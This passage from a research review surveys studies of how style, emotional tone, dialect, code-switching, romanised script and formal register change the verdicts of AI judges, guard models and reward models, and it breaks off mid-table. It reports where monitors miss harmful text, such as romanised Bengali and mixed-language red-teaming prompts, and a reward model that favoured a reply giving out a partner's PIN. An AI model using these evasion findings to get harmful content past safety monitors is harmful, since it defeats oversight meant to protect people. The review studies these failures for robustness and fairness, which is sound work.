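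The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. When the two answers were identical, their order produced a bias of at most 0.04.

People may also find markdown easier to read, so two people chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the AI judges picked it 73–97% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time. There were only two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But even the upper end of the margin of error for people's preference, about 70%, is well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

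The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. In creative writing, their bias scores were 0.25 and 0 respectively, and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Headings and lists may help in technical explanations, so some of the preference may not be bias. Each of these scores comes from only ten questions.

Emotional tone has a similarly large effect on current models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five AI judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer. They used versions that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Depending on the judge, 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts changed, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the judge saw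 the same pair again.

This average combines two very different cases. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the share of verdicts in its favour by 55 to 77 percentage points, while rewriting the worse answer reduced its share by at most 4 points. The judges marked down emotional writing, which can't change the verdict when the rewritten answer was already losing. A test that rewrote only the worse answers would have found almost no effect.

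The pairs may exaggerate the influence of tone, because the two answers in each differ mainly in clarity and coherence, and an angry or fearful rewrite can easily be less clear. Lukassen and colleagues took the rewrites from an existing benchmark and did no human checks beyond those its makers had reported. Some rewrites flipped almost every AI judge's verdict and others almost none, and the researchers acknowledge that the rewrites may have changed more than tone.

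They also tested eight models that return a probability for each possible verdict. In most of their tests, style mainly changed low-probability verdicts, with 30% of those below 0.6 flipping, against 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone flipped even high-probability verdicts. When the better answer was the emotional one, a typical model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%.

The effects look much smaller when an AI judge scores one answer at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six AI judges to score answers from 1 to 10. Padding answers with extra words lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 8.78, while inserting a factual error lowered it to 4.00. Most of the other judges also scored wordy versions slightly lower. However, Gao and colleagues had selected answers that already scored near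 the top of the scale, which left little room for any style to raise a score. Even a third of a point can also decide a comparison between two nearly equal answers.

AI judges and people can disagree widely about which stories are better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them 55.2% of the time. The judge's preference was partly associated with surface style, but the paired stories also differed in content, so we can't tell how much of the gap style caused.

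### Why the figures differ so much

Set side by side, the studies of harm monitors measure quite different things.

| Study | What changed | What the figure counts | Result across monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinneri and Louizos | The whole reply, in several ordinary paraphrases | Replies first rated unsafe that flip at least once | 36–75% |
| Pinneri and Louizos | The same | Replies first rated safe that flip at least once | 0.06–0.8% |
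| Eiras and colleagues | The whole reply, as a narrative | Net change in the miss rate | −2 to +24 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tone-only text around the reply | Correct verdicts that become wrong | Up to 2.1% on average |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claim-adding text around the reply | Correct verdicts that become wrong | Up to 19.9% for one addition |
| Demirkiran and Ernstberger | The English wording of a user's request | All changed verdicts, minus those that a change of spacing also caused | Up to 1.4 points on average |

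Much of the range in flip rates comes from the choice of denominator alone, as the two figures for the smaller ShieldGemma show. Counting a reply as flipped if any of several paraphrases changes the verdict raises the rate further. A net change in the miss rate hides flips in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

The kind of text matters as well. In one study, after ordinary paraphrase, the larger Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on half of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe. In another, rewriting harmful replies as narratives did not increase its misses. A likely reason is that the first study used replies to prompts about social groups, where the harm is often implicit and a few words can change the verdict. The second used replies to openly harmful requests, which probably scored much further from the threshold, though Eiras and colleagues report no scores that would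 confirm this.

How much of the text is restyled may also matter. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the user's request, so the monitors still had the original evidence of what the agent was about to do. Averaged over six kinds of English rewording, the effect was at most 1.4 percentage points beyond the placebo. Heavier rewording made hardly any difference for most monitors. The clearest exceptions were Google's Gemma 4 26B, whose rate rose from 0.6% for the lightest third of rewordings to 1.6% for the heaviest, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which rose from 0.7% to 1.8%.

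Monitors differ greatly even when they are tested on the same texts and their errors are counted the same way. In the narrative test, one guard model missed 12 more harmful replies and another missed one fewer. An average over several monitors is therefore weak evidence about any particular one, and so is a result for another model of the same type. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are both guard models, but only one had a serious weakness to any of the additions tested.

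Among harm monitors, the highest rates of changed verdicts come from guard models released in 2024, and several of the lowest from 2026. The studies used different texts and rewriting methods, so the lower figures can't be credited to newer models alone. Lukassen and colleagues had old and new AI judges compare the quality of the same pairs of answers, and the newer models were not consistently less sensitive to presentation. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the models of 2026. Emotional tone changed 17 and 30 for the two older models, and 29 to 38 for the new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while the newer models marked them down.

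## Does dialect change the verdict, and in which direction?

Writing in a dialect can increase a monitor's false alarms or its misses, and sometimes reduces one of them, depending on the monitor and the dialect. Research on the subject began with false alarms, after toxicity classifiers turned out to flag posts in African American English unusually often.

### Tweets in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive"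 in the larger one (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on tweets in African American English and in "white-aligned" English, the variety the model associated with white neighbourhoods.

| Training collection | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Calls a tweet offensive when people did not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
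| Smaller | Calls a tweet harmless when people did not | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger | Calls a tweet abusive when people did not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | Calls a tweet harmless when people called it hateful, abusive or spam | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers produced more false alarms for African American English and more misses for white-aligned English, as one would expect if African American English raised the harm score regardless of content. The actual false-alarm rates may be even higher, because the crowdworkers' labels served as the correct answers. If a crowdworker wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that did the same was counted as correct.

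In a separate set of 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, a classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call African American authors' tweets offensive. The result therefore did not depend entirely on guessing dialect from vocabulary. Similarly, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second as an inoffensive way to say the first.

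In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who wrote mostly in African American English and 14.5 million by users of white-aligned English. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the African American English sample offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned sample. Another labeled 17.8% and 8.0% abusive, respectively. Across the five classifiers, nine of the eleven negative labels were significantly more common for the African American English sample, one showed no difference, and one, racism, was rarer (0.1% against 0.3%).

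Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these rates show how often tweets were flagged, not how often they were flagged wrongly. Differences in vocabulary may also explain some of the gaps. One reclaimed slur was fifteen times as common in the African American English tweets. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets with this slur, and then only tweets with a common sexist insult. Most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. Among tweets with the slur, one classifier flagged 57.8% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned English tweets.

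The classifiers trained on the two collections that Sap and colleagues also used put nearly every tweet with either word into some harmful category, whatever the dialect. For those tweets, dialect could affect which category the classifier chose but could hardly affect whether it flagged the tweet. Individual words probably account for much of the overall gap in these two classifiers. A smaller gap remained in others, such as the harassment classifier, which flagged 8.5% of the African American English tweets with the slur and 7.8% of the white-aligned ones.

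Neither study compared the same content in two dialects, so neither shows exactly how much of the gap is due to dialect. Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) later reduced this problem by controlling statistically for vocabulary, grammar and meaning in Twitter and YouTube posts and in transcribed interviews. It still found a bias against African American English expressions in most of the tools tested.

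### When annotators know the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing a tweet's dialect changes how people label it. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, using different crowdworkers for each condition. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly.

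When raters were given no information about dialect or race, they said in 42.5% of ratings that an African American English tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they were prompted to consider the author's race. With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. Raters' answers about whether the tweet offended them personally changed less, and only the prompt about race produced a significant drop, from 0.33 to 0.25.

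Raters saw the same words in every condition, so part of the association between dialect and offensiveness must come from the raters themselves. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the raters were white. But raters' attitudes also matter when nobody prompts them. Sabadin and colleagues summarise later research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

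### The same prompt in five dialects

Paired texts allow a more direct test. Kim and colleagues took 2,400 harmless image-generation prompts, adapted from photo captions, and 2,216 harmful ones from a safety benchmark. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Chicano English is associated with Mexican American communities.

All the versions then went through three monitors. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier. LatentGuard flags a prompt if its similarity to a set of harmful concepts exceeds a threshold. The third is OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text in several categories of harm. The table converts their false-alarm rates into counts per 10,000 harmless prompts.

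| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 1,558 | 379 | 21 |
| African American | 3,237 | 808 | 9 |
| Chicano | 4,375 | 283 | 21 |
| Singaporean | 2,129 | 862 | 25 |
| Indian | 1,570 | 129 | 17 |
| Jamaican | 804 | 646 | 17 |

Rewriting 10,000 harmless prompts in Chicano English would cause about 2,800 more false alarms from NSFW-T. OpenAI's service would raise almost no false alarms in any variety of English. The small differences between varieties in its results are not meaningful, because they come from two to six false alarms among the 2,400 prompts actually tested.

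The next table shows the share of harmful prompts that each monitor caught.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

African American English made NSFW-T flag about 17 percentage points more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold would produce a similar pattern. With Jamaican English, however, NSFW-T caught slightly more harmful prompts, and its false alarms fell by almost half.

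For African American English, the share of harmful prompts that LatentGuard flagged rose from 37.3% to 52.4%. Kim and colleagues call this "over-flagging", but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so the rise means LatentGuard missed fewer of them. The harm to speakers comes from false alarms, which roughly doubled.

OpenAI's service, by contrast, caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points in African American English and 4.6 in Jamaican English, relative drops of about 10% and 15%. It also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False alarms did not change significantly in German or Arabic.

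### Is it the dialect, or just unfamiliar text?

A monitor trained mostly on standard English might react to any unusual text, whether or not it is in a dialect. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the standard prompts. They replaced, deleted or swapped letters until the altered prompt was as far from the original as the dialect version was. To measure distance they used CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a mathematical space, so that texts with similar content tend to lie close together. They repeated the process with five sets of random errors and subtracted the average effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect:

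Dialect-specific effect = change with dialect − change with typos

| Monitor and measure | Variety | Change with dialect (points) | Change with typos (points) | Dialect-specific effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, false alarms | Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | +28.3 |
| NSFW-T, false alarms | African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +16.8 |
| NSFW-T, false alarms | Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, false alarms | African American | +4.3 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
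| LatentGuard, false alarms | Jamaican | +2.7 | +5.2 | −2.5 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | African American | −3.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| OpenAI, harmful prompts caught | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 | −1.8 |

NSFW-T raised more false alarms on the Chicano and African American English versions. Typos left its false alarms almost unchanged, so something particular to those versions caused the increase. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

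The results for the other two monitors are less clear than Kim and colleagues' overall conclusion that the penalty reflects dialect rather than unfamiliarity. Typos alone account for most of LatentGuard's additional false alarms in African American English, and they raised its false alarms more than Jamaican English did. They also account for about 60% of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harmful prompts in Jamaican English, leaving only about 2 points specific to the dialect.

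Indian English had almost no dialect-specific effect on NSFW-T's false alarms or on either of the OpenAI measures. Kim and colleagues infer that the monitors don't react to non-standard grammar as such, but wrongly associate harm with the features of marginalised dialects. The evidence comes mainly from the harmless prompts, where the Indian English versions differed from the originals about as much as the Singaporean ones, which did raise NSFW-T's false alarms. The harmful prompts are weaker evidence because they hardly changed when rewritten in Indian English (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is identical). But NSFW-T's false alarms didn't rise for Jamaican English, as they should have if it associated harm with marginalised dialects in general.

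The control is also imperfect because it matches distances as measured by CLIP, and a prompt that is moderately unusual for CLIP could be much more or less unusual for another model. Typos break familiar words into fragments, while a dialect mostly uses real words in different combinations. The comparison therefore rules out a general reaction to garbled text, but not every explanation based on unfamiliarity.

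### The limits of machine-made dialect

Real people wrote the 2019 tweets, but the tweets weren't matched for content. Kim and colleagues' prompts are matched, but the dialect versions were machine-written and no native speaker checked them. In the skateboard example, GPT-5.4 turned a jump trick into "a sick jump trick and stuff", which is casual slang used by speakers of many dialects, not a feature of African American grammar. NSFW-T may have reacted to the slang. If so, the result would still show sensitivity to style, but it would overstate the effect of dialect on speakers who don't use such slang.

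The harmless Chicano English prompts, which showed the largest effect, were also among the most heavily rewritten. Their CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.61, not far above the 0.56 between two different prompts on the same kind of subject, though CLIP may handle dialect badly, which would lower the score. Changed meaning is unlikely to explain most of the false alarms. When Kim and colleagues translated these prompts back, a content-checking model did not consistently label 6.8% of them "same content". Even if all of those had become harmful, they could explain only about a quarter of the 28-point increase.

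Such faults could more easily explain the small drops in OpenAI's detection. On a five-point harmfulness scale, an AI judge gave the original harmful prompts an average of 2.64, and the back-translations from African American and Jamaican English 2.59 and 2.60. The differences are tiny, but lower harmfulness would make a monitor catch less. The test set also excludes any harmful prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to translate into all five dialects, so the results may not hold for the most extreme content.

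Studies in this area often use machine-made dialect because matched texts by native speakers are scarce. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) tested language models that detect hate speech and found that dialect features flipped more verdicts than explicitly stating the speaker's ethnicity did. Larger models changed their verdicts less. The paper used Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.4, to produce the dialect versions, so more of the flips may be due to translation errors.

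### How consistently AI judges rate dialects

AI judges are also sensitive to dialect when they rate toxicity, but so far their ratings seem to differ more from human ratings than from one dialect to another. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) converted sentences from ToxiGen into 60 language varieties, including ten non-standard dialects of English. Translation software produced most versions, and a program that applies grammatical rules produced the English dialects. Five AI judges rated 380 sentences from 1 (neutral) to 5 (inciting violence or severe hate).

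For each sentence, Faisal and colleagues calculated how far the ratings of the dialect versions typically differed from the rating of the standard version. They averaged this deviation, D, over all sentences and divided by 4, the largest difference possible on the scale:

Consistency = 1 − D/4

For English, consistency ranged from 79% to 88%. Averaged over all ten language groups, it ranged from 83% to 91%. Consistency here measures how close the ratings were, not how many stayed the same. At 88%, ratings typically differed by about half a point, and at 79% by about 0.8 points. Either difference could change a verdict near a threshold.

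Agreement with human ratings was much lower, at 57–69%, or a typical difference of 1.3–1.7 points. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent judge across dialects on average but agreed least with the human ratings, so consistency across dialects does not show that a judge is accurate.

The comparison between judges is unreliable for two of the five, because Google's Gemma 3 gave a usable rating for every variety on only 13 of the 380 sentences, and Mistral NeMo on only 61. Gemma 3 had the lowest score for English, and without these two judges the range for English narrows to 85–88%. The formula also doesn't account for the noise floor, so part of the measured inconsistency may be unrelated to dialect.

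Consistency scores don't show whether dialect raises or lowers a rating, so Faisal and colleagues tracked how ratings changed between standard English and varieties of the other languages. When a judge had rated the English sentence 4 or 5, the rating fell in about half of cases on average. Results varied widely for sentences first rated 1 or 2. GPT-4.1 usually raised these ratings in fewer than 10% of cases, but Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in up to 59% for Sotho, a language group of southern Africa. Some of this movement is inevitable, because a rating at the top of the scale can only fall. The comparison also mixes the effect of dialect with the effect of switching languages, which is a much larger change.

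### Reward models and African American English

Reward models show a related bias in their preferences, rather than in verdicts on harm. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better reply with a worse one. A reward model is correct if it scores the better reply higher. The researchers converted both the prompts and the replies into African American English, using rules for grammar and pronunciation.

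All 17 reward models became less accurate, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's phone PIN. In the standard English version, the reward model scored a refusal higher, but in the dialect version it scored a reply that supplied a number higher.

All 17 reward models also scored the standard version of a reply higher than its dialect version, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training with them would therefore tend to push a chat model towards answering in standard English. Not every speaker would object to this. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

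Text written by people gave a different result. Mire and colleagues tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets with standard English equivalents. Six reward models scored the standard version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets without a prompt are unlike what these models normally score, which may explain part of the reversal. In the other pairs, the conversion into dialect may also have produced awkward text. In earlier research, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the output of the pronunciation rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. A reward model that penalizes odd spelling would therefore appear biased against the dialect. Awkward text is less likely to explain the loss of accuracy, because both replies being compared had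 gone through the same conversion.

### Who bears the errors

Writing in a dialect does not reliably get harmful text past a monitor. In Kim and colleagues' test, NSFW-T and LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English. Only OpenAI's service consistently caught fewer, and it already missed 70% of the harmful prompts in standard English, compared with 75% in Jamaican English. These are net changes, so dialect may still have helped individual prompts evade detection.

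*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two chat models refused fewer requests when the accompanying instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. This result concerns refusals, not a monitor's verdicts.

Ordinary speakers cannot choose the monitor and usually have no reason to expect a problem. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, NSFW-T would raise about 22 false alarms for each harmful prompt it caught in standard English, and about 57 in Chicano English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that dialect bias on social media causes more posts by Black authors to be suppressed, and for these authors African American English often also expresses a cultural identity.

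A system can fail dialect speakers without issuing a verdict. PromptGuard, which Kim and colleagues also tested, adds a safety signal to every prompt to steer an image generator away from harmful content. It made images match the request markedly less well for about 20% of harmless prompts in standard English and 40–50% in the five dialects. Even Indian English, which barely affected the text monitors, reached 40%. The measure is coarse, since a change in style or layout can also lower the match.

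Speakers who notice that a system works badly for them often adapt their language to it. Mire and colleagues review interviews and surveys in which some speakers of African American English said they switched to standard English in advance to get better results.

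## What happens with mixed languages, other scripts and formal registers?

Many people also mix two languages in a message, spell their own language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, or switch to formal prose for a stranger. Monitors often do worse on such text, for any of three reasons. The monitor may have seen little of the language or script during training. Mixing may cause errors even if the monitor handles each language well separately. Or the register may suggest who is writing and why, as the style of a newspaper report does. Most tests change at least two of these factors at once.

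### Mixed text and translated text

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, compared eleven monitors on English, translated and code-switched text, including three versions of their own guard model. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One test set, Aegis, contains labelled safety data in all three forms. The other, the Code-Switching Red-Teaming set, merges versions of a harmful request in several languages into one prompt. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

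| Monitor | Aegis: English | Aegis: translated | Aegis: code-switched | Red-teaming: English | Red-teaming: code-switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| MD Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| DuoGuard | 83.4 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 89.2 | 52.8 |
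| Perspective API | 31.2 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 53.8 | 32.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 | 82.8 | 74.2 |
| Google moderation | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen) | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 87.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 | 95.2 | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard (small) | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |

The paper's own table seems to swap two of DuoGuard's red-teaming scores, and the 52.8 for code-switched text assumes that it does.

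On Aegis, every monitor except Google's scored higher on code-switched text than on fully translated text. The difference was largest for MD Judge, which lost 40 points when the text was entirely in another language but only 9 when it was mixed. The most likely reason is that the mixed versions keep some English, which these monitors handle best. MD Judge lost 41 points on the red-teaming prompts, which merge several languages and probably keep less English.

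Kumar and colleagues note that only a few of the original red-teaming prompts are innocuous, so F1 on this set mostly measures misses. If a monitor raises no false alarms, F1 = 2R/(1 + R), where R is the share of harmful prompts it catches. Under that assumption, MD Judge's fall from 91.2 to 50.0 would mean that it caught about 33% of the harmful prompts instead of 84%. But a monitor that flagged every mixed-language message would also get an excellent score, so the red-teaming results barely measure false alarms for people who ordinarily write this way.

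In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) made their own code-switched prompts from MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in several languages. F1 fell by 1.5 points for their own guard model, 3.6 for Llama Guard 3, 13.3 for WildGuard and 41.1 for Aegis 2.0. It fell by only 2.4 for GuardReasoner, which, like Aegis 2.0, was trained on English safety data alone and builds on the same family of Llama models. So a monitor can handle mixed text without multilingual safety training. Yang and colleagues attribute GuardReasoner's small drop to the reasoning it writes before its verdict, but it also had about four times as much training data as Aegis 2.0. The method of mixing matters too, since DuoGuard scored 71.2 on these prompts and apparently 52.8 on the red-teaming set.

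### The same prompt in another script

Romanised text spells a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, as in the Hindi greeting "aap kaise hain" ("how are you"). It is a normal way to write. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised.

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of script from the effect of mixing languages. The researchers took 2,049 test prompts in Bengali (also called Bangla) and made two more versions of each. For the mixed version, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. For the romanised version, a language model converted the prompt to Latin script but kept the words and their order. The researchers then tested three guard models and six AI judges on all the versions.

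| Monitor | Misses: Bengali script | Misses: mixed | Misses: romanised | False alarms: Bengali script | False alarms: romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen) | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard, built for Indian languages | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| Six AI judges, average | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

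Mixing languages raised the guard models' miss rates by only 2 to 3 points, but romanisation nearly doubled PolyGuard's miss rate and more than doubled IndicGuard's. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful prompts when they were romanised, but its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 20%. The effect on the AI judges also varied widely. Cohere's Command A+ passed 87.8% of the harmful prompts when they were romanised, up from 49.2%, while the share passed by Google's Gemma 4 31B rose only from 47.4% to 49.1%.

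The language of the inserted words (English, Hindi or Urdu) made little difference, which fits poorly with the idea that English words make mixed text easier to judge. But the software swapped words without regard to grammar, so the English fragments may not have formed phrases a monitor could use. Nobody checked the rewritten prompts by hand, and naturally mixed text could be easier or harder to read than these prompts. The false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because 576 of the 698 harmless prompts were customer complaints built from templates.

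Classifiers seem to struggle with romanised Bengali more because they lack training on it than because it has no standard spelling and loses some distinctions between sounds, which could make it harder for anyone to read. When Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier only on prompts in Bengali script, it scored 87.2 on that script and 39.4 on romanised prompts (an F1 score averaged over four levels of severity). When they trained the same model only on romanised prompts, it scored 80.2 on those and 44.7 on Bengali script.

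The problem also occurs in tasks other than judging harm. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of language models that sort medical messages by urgency, found that five models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on romanised messages than on the same messages in native script.

### Eleven languages and native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues compared the five monitors on English HateCheck sentences as part of a larger test in eleven languages. The test measured how well each monitor could tell implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble it. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences, and the researchers compared each monitor's performance with that of individual native-speaking annotators.

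The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(s(harmful) > s(harmless)) + ½ P(s(harmful) = s(harmless))

The AUC is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless text in which the monitor scores the harmful text higher. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a text. PolyGuard, for example, has an AUC of 0.87 in English, although it flagged six in ten of the harmless look-alikes at its usual threshold.

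Annotators and word lists give only yes-or-no verdicts, so their AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful texts they flag and the share of harmless texts they pass.

| Language | Native annotators | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, large | Qwen3Guard, small | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
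| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
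| Hindi, romanised | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In 51 of the 55 monitor-language pairs, the monitor did worse than the annotators by more than sampling error could explain. The exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and all three guard models in French. The French result is weak evidence about the guards, because the annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences as hateful.

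Larger guard models did much better in nine of the languages. PolyGuard and the large Qwen3Guard both averaged an AUC of 0.81 in those languages, against 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, the larger models stayed close to chance. PolyGuard's training data covers Arabic and Hindi, but much of it is machine translation, which normally produces Hindi in its native script, Devanagari.

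In romanised Hindi, the large Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless sentences and 22.9% of the hateful ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. Its false-alarm rate was still lower than in any other language, so an audit that counted only false alarms would have ranked romanised Hindi as the best-served language. The word list had no false alarms because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari and never matched anything. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, its highest miss rate after Hindi.

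The test suite has no Devanagari version of the Hindi sentences, so it can't show whether the language or the script caused the failure. The Bengali results make script a plausible cause, but the Arabic sentences were in their usual script, so script can't explain that failure. The sentences also aren't translations of one another, so some languages may have harder sentences.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five monitors classify text mainly by its form rather than by what it does. Part of the shortfall may instead come from different definitions of hate speech. The annotators applied the test suite's definition, whereas the guard models follow broader safety rules and may flag a sentence that quotes hate to condemn it. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and so have a commercial interest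 in this conclusion. They did not test any Tuteliq product.

### Formal and colloquial Bengali

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) introduced BanglaSafe, a set of 879 harmful prompts about crimes and abuses in Bangladesh. The prompts come in five conditions, two in English and three in Bengali. The study's main outcome is how 18 chat models replied, not monitors' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, sorted the 15,822 replies into refusals, replies that discussed only law or policy, partly unsafe replies and fully harmful ones.

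Islam and colleagues also gave the prompts alone to two guard models, whose misses are in the last two columns of the table.

| Condition | Chat models: unsafe or partly unsafe replies | Chat models: fully harmful replies | Llama Guard 4: prompts missed | gpt-oss-safeguard: prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 50.4% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| English, institutional researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 9.8% |
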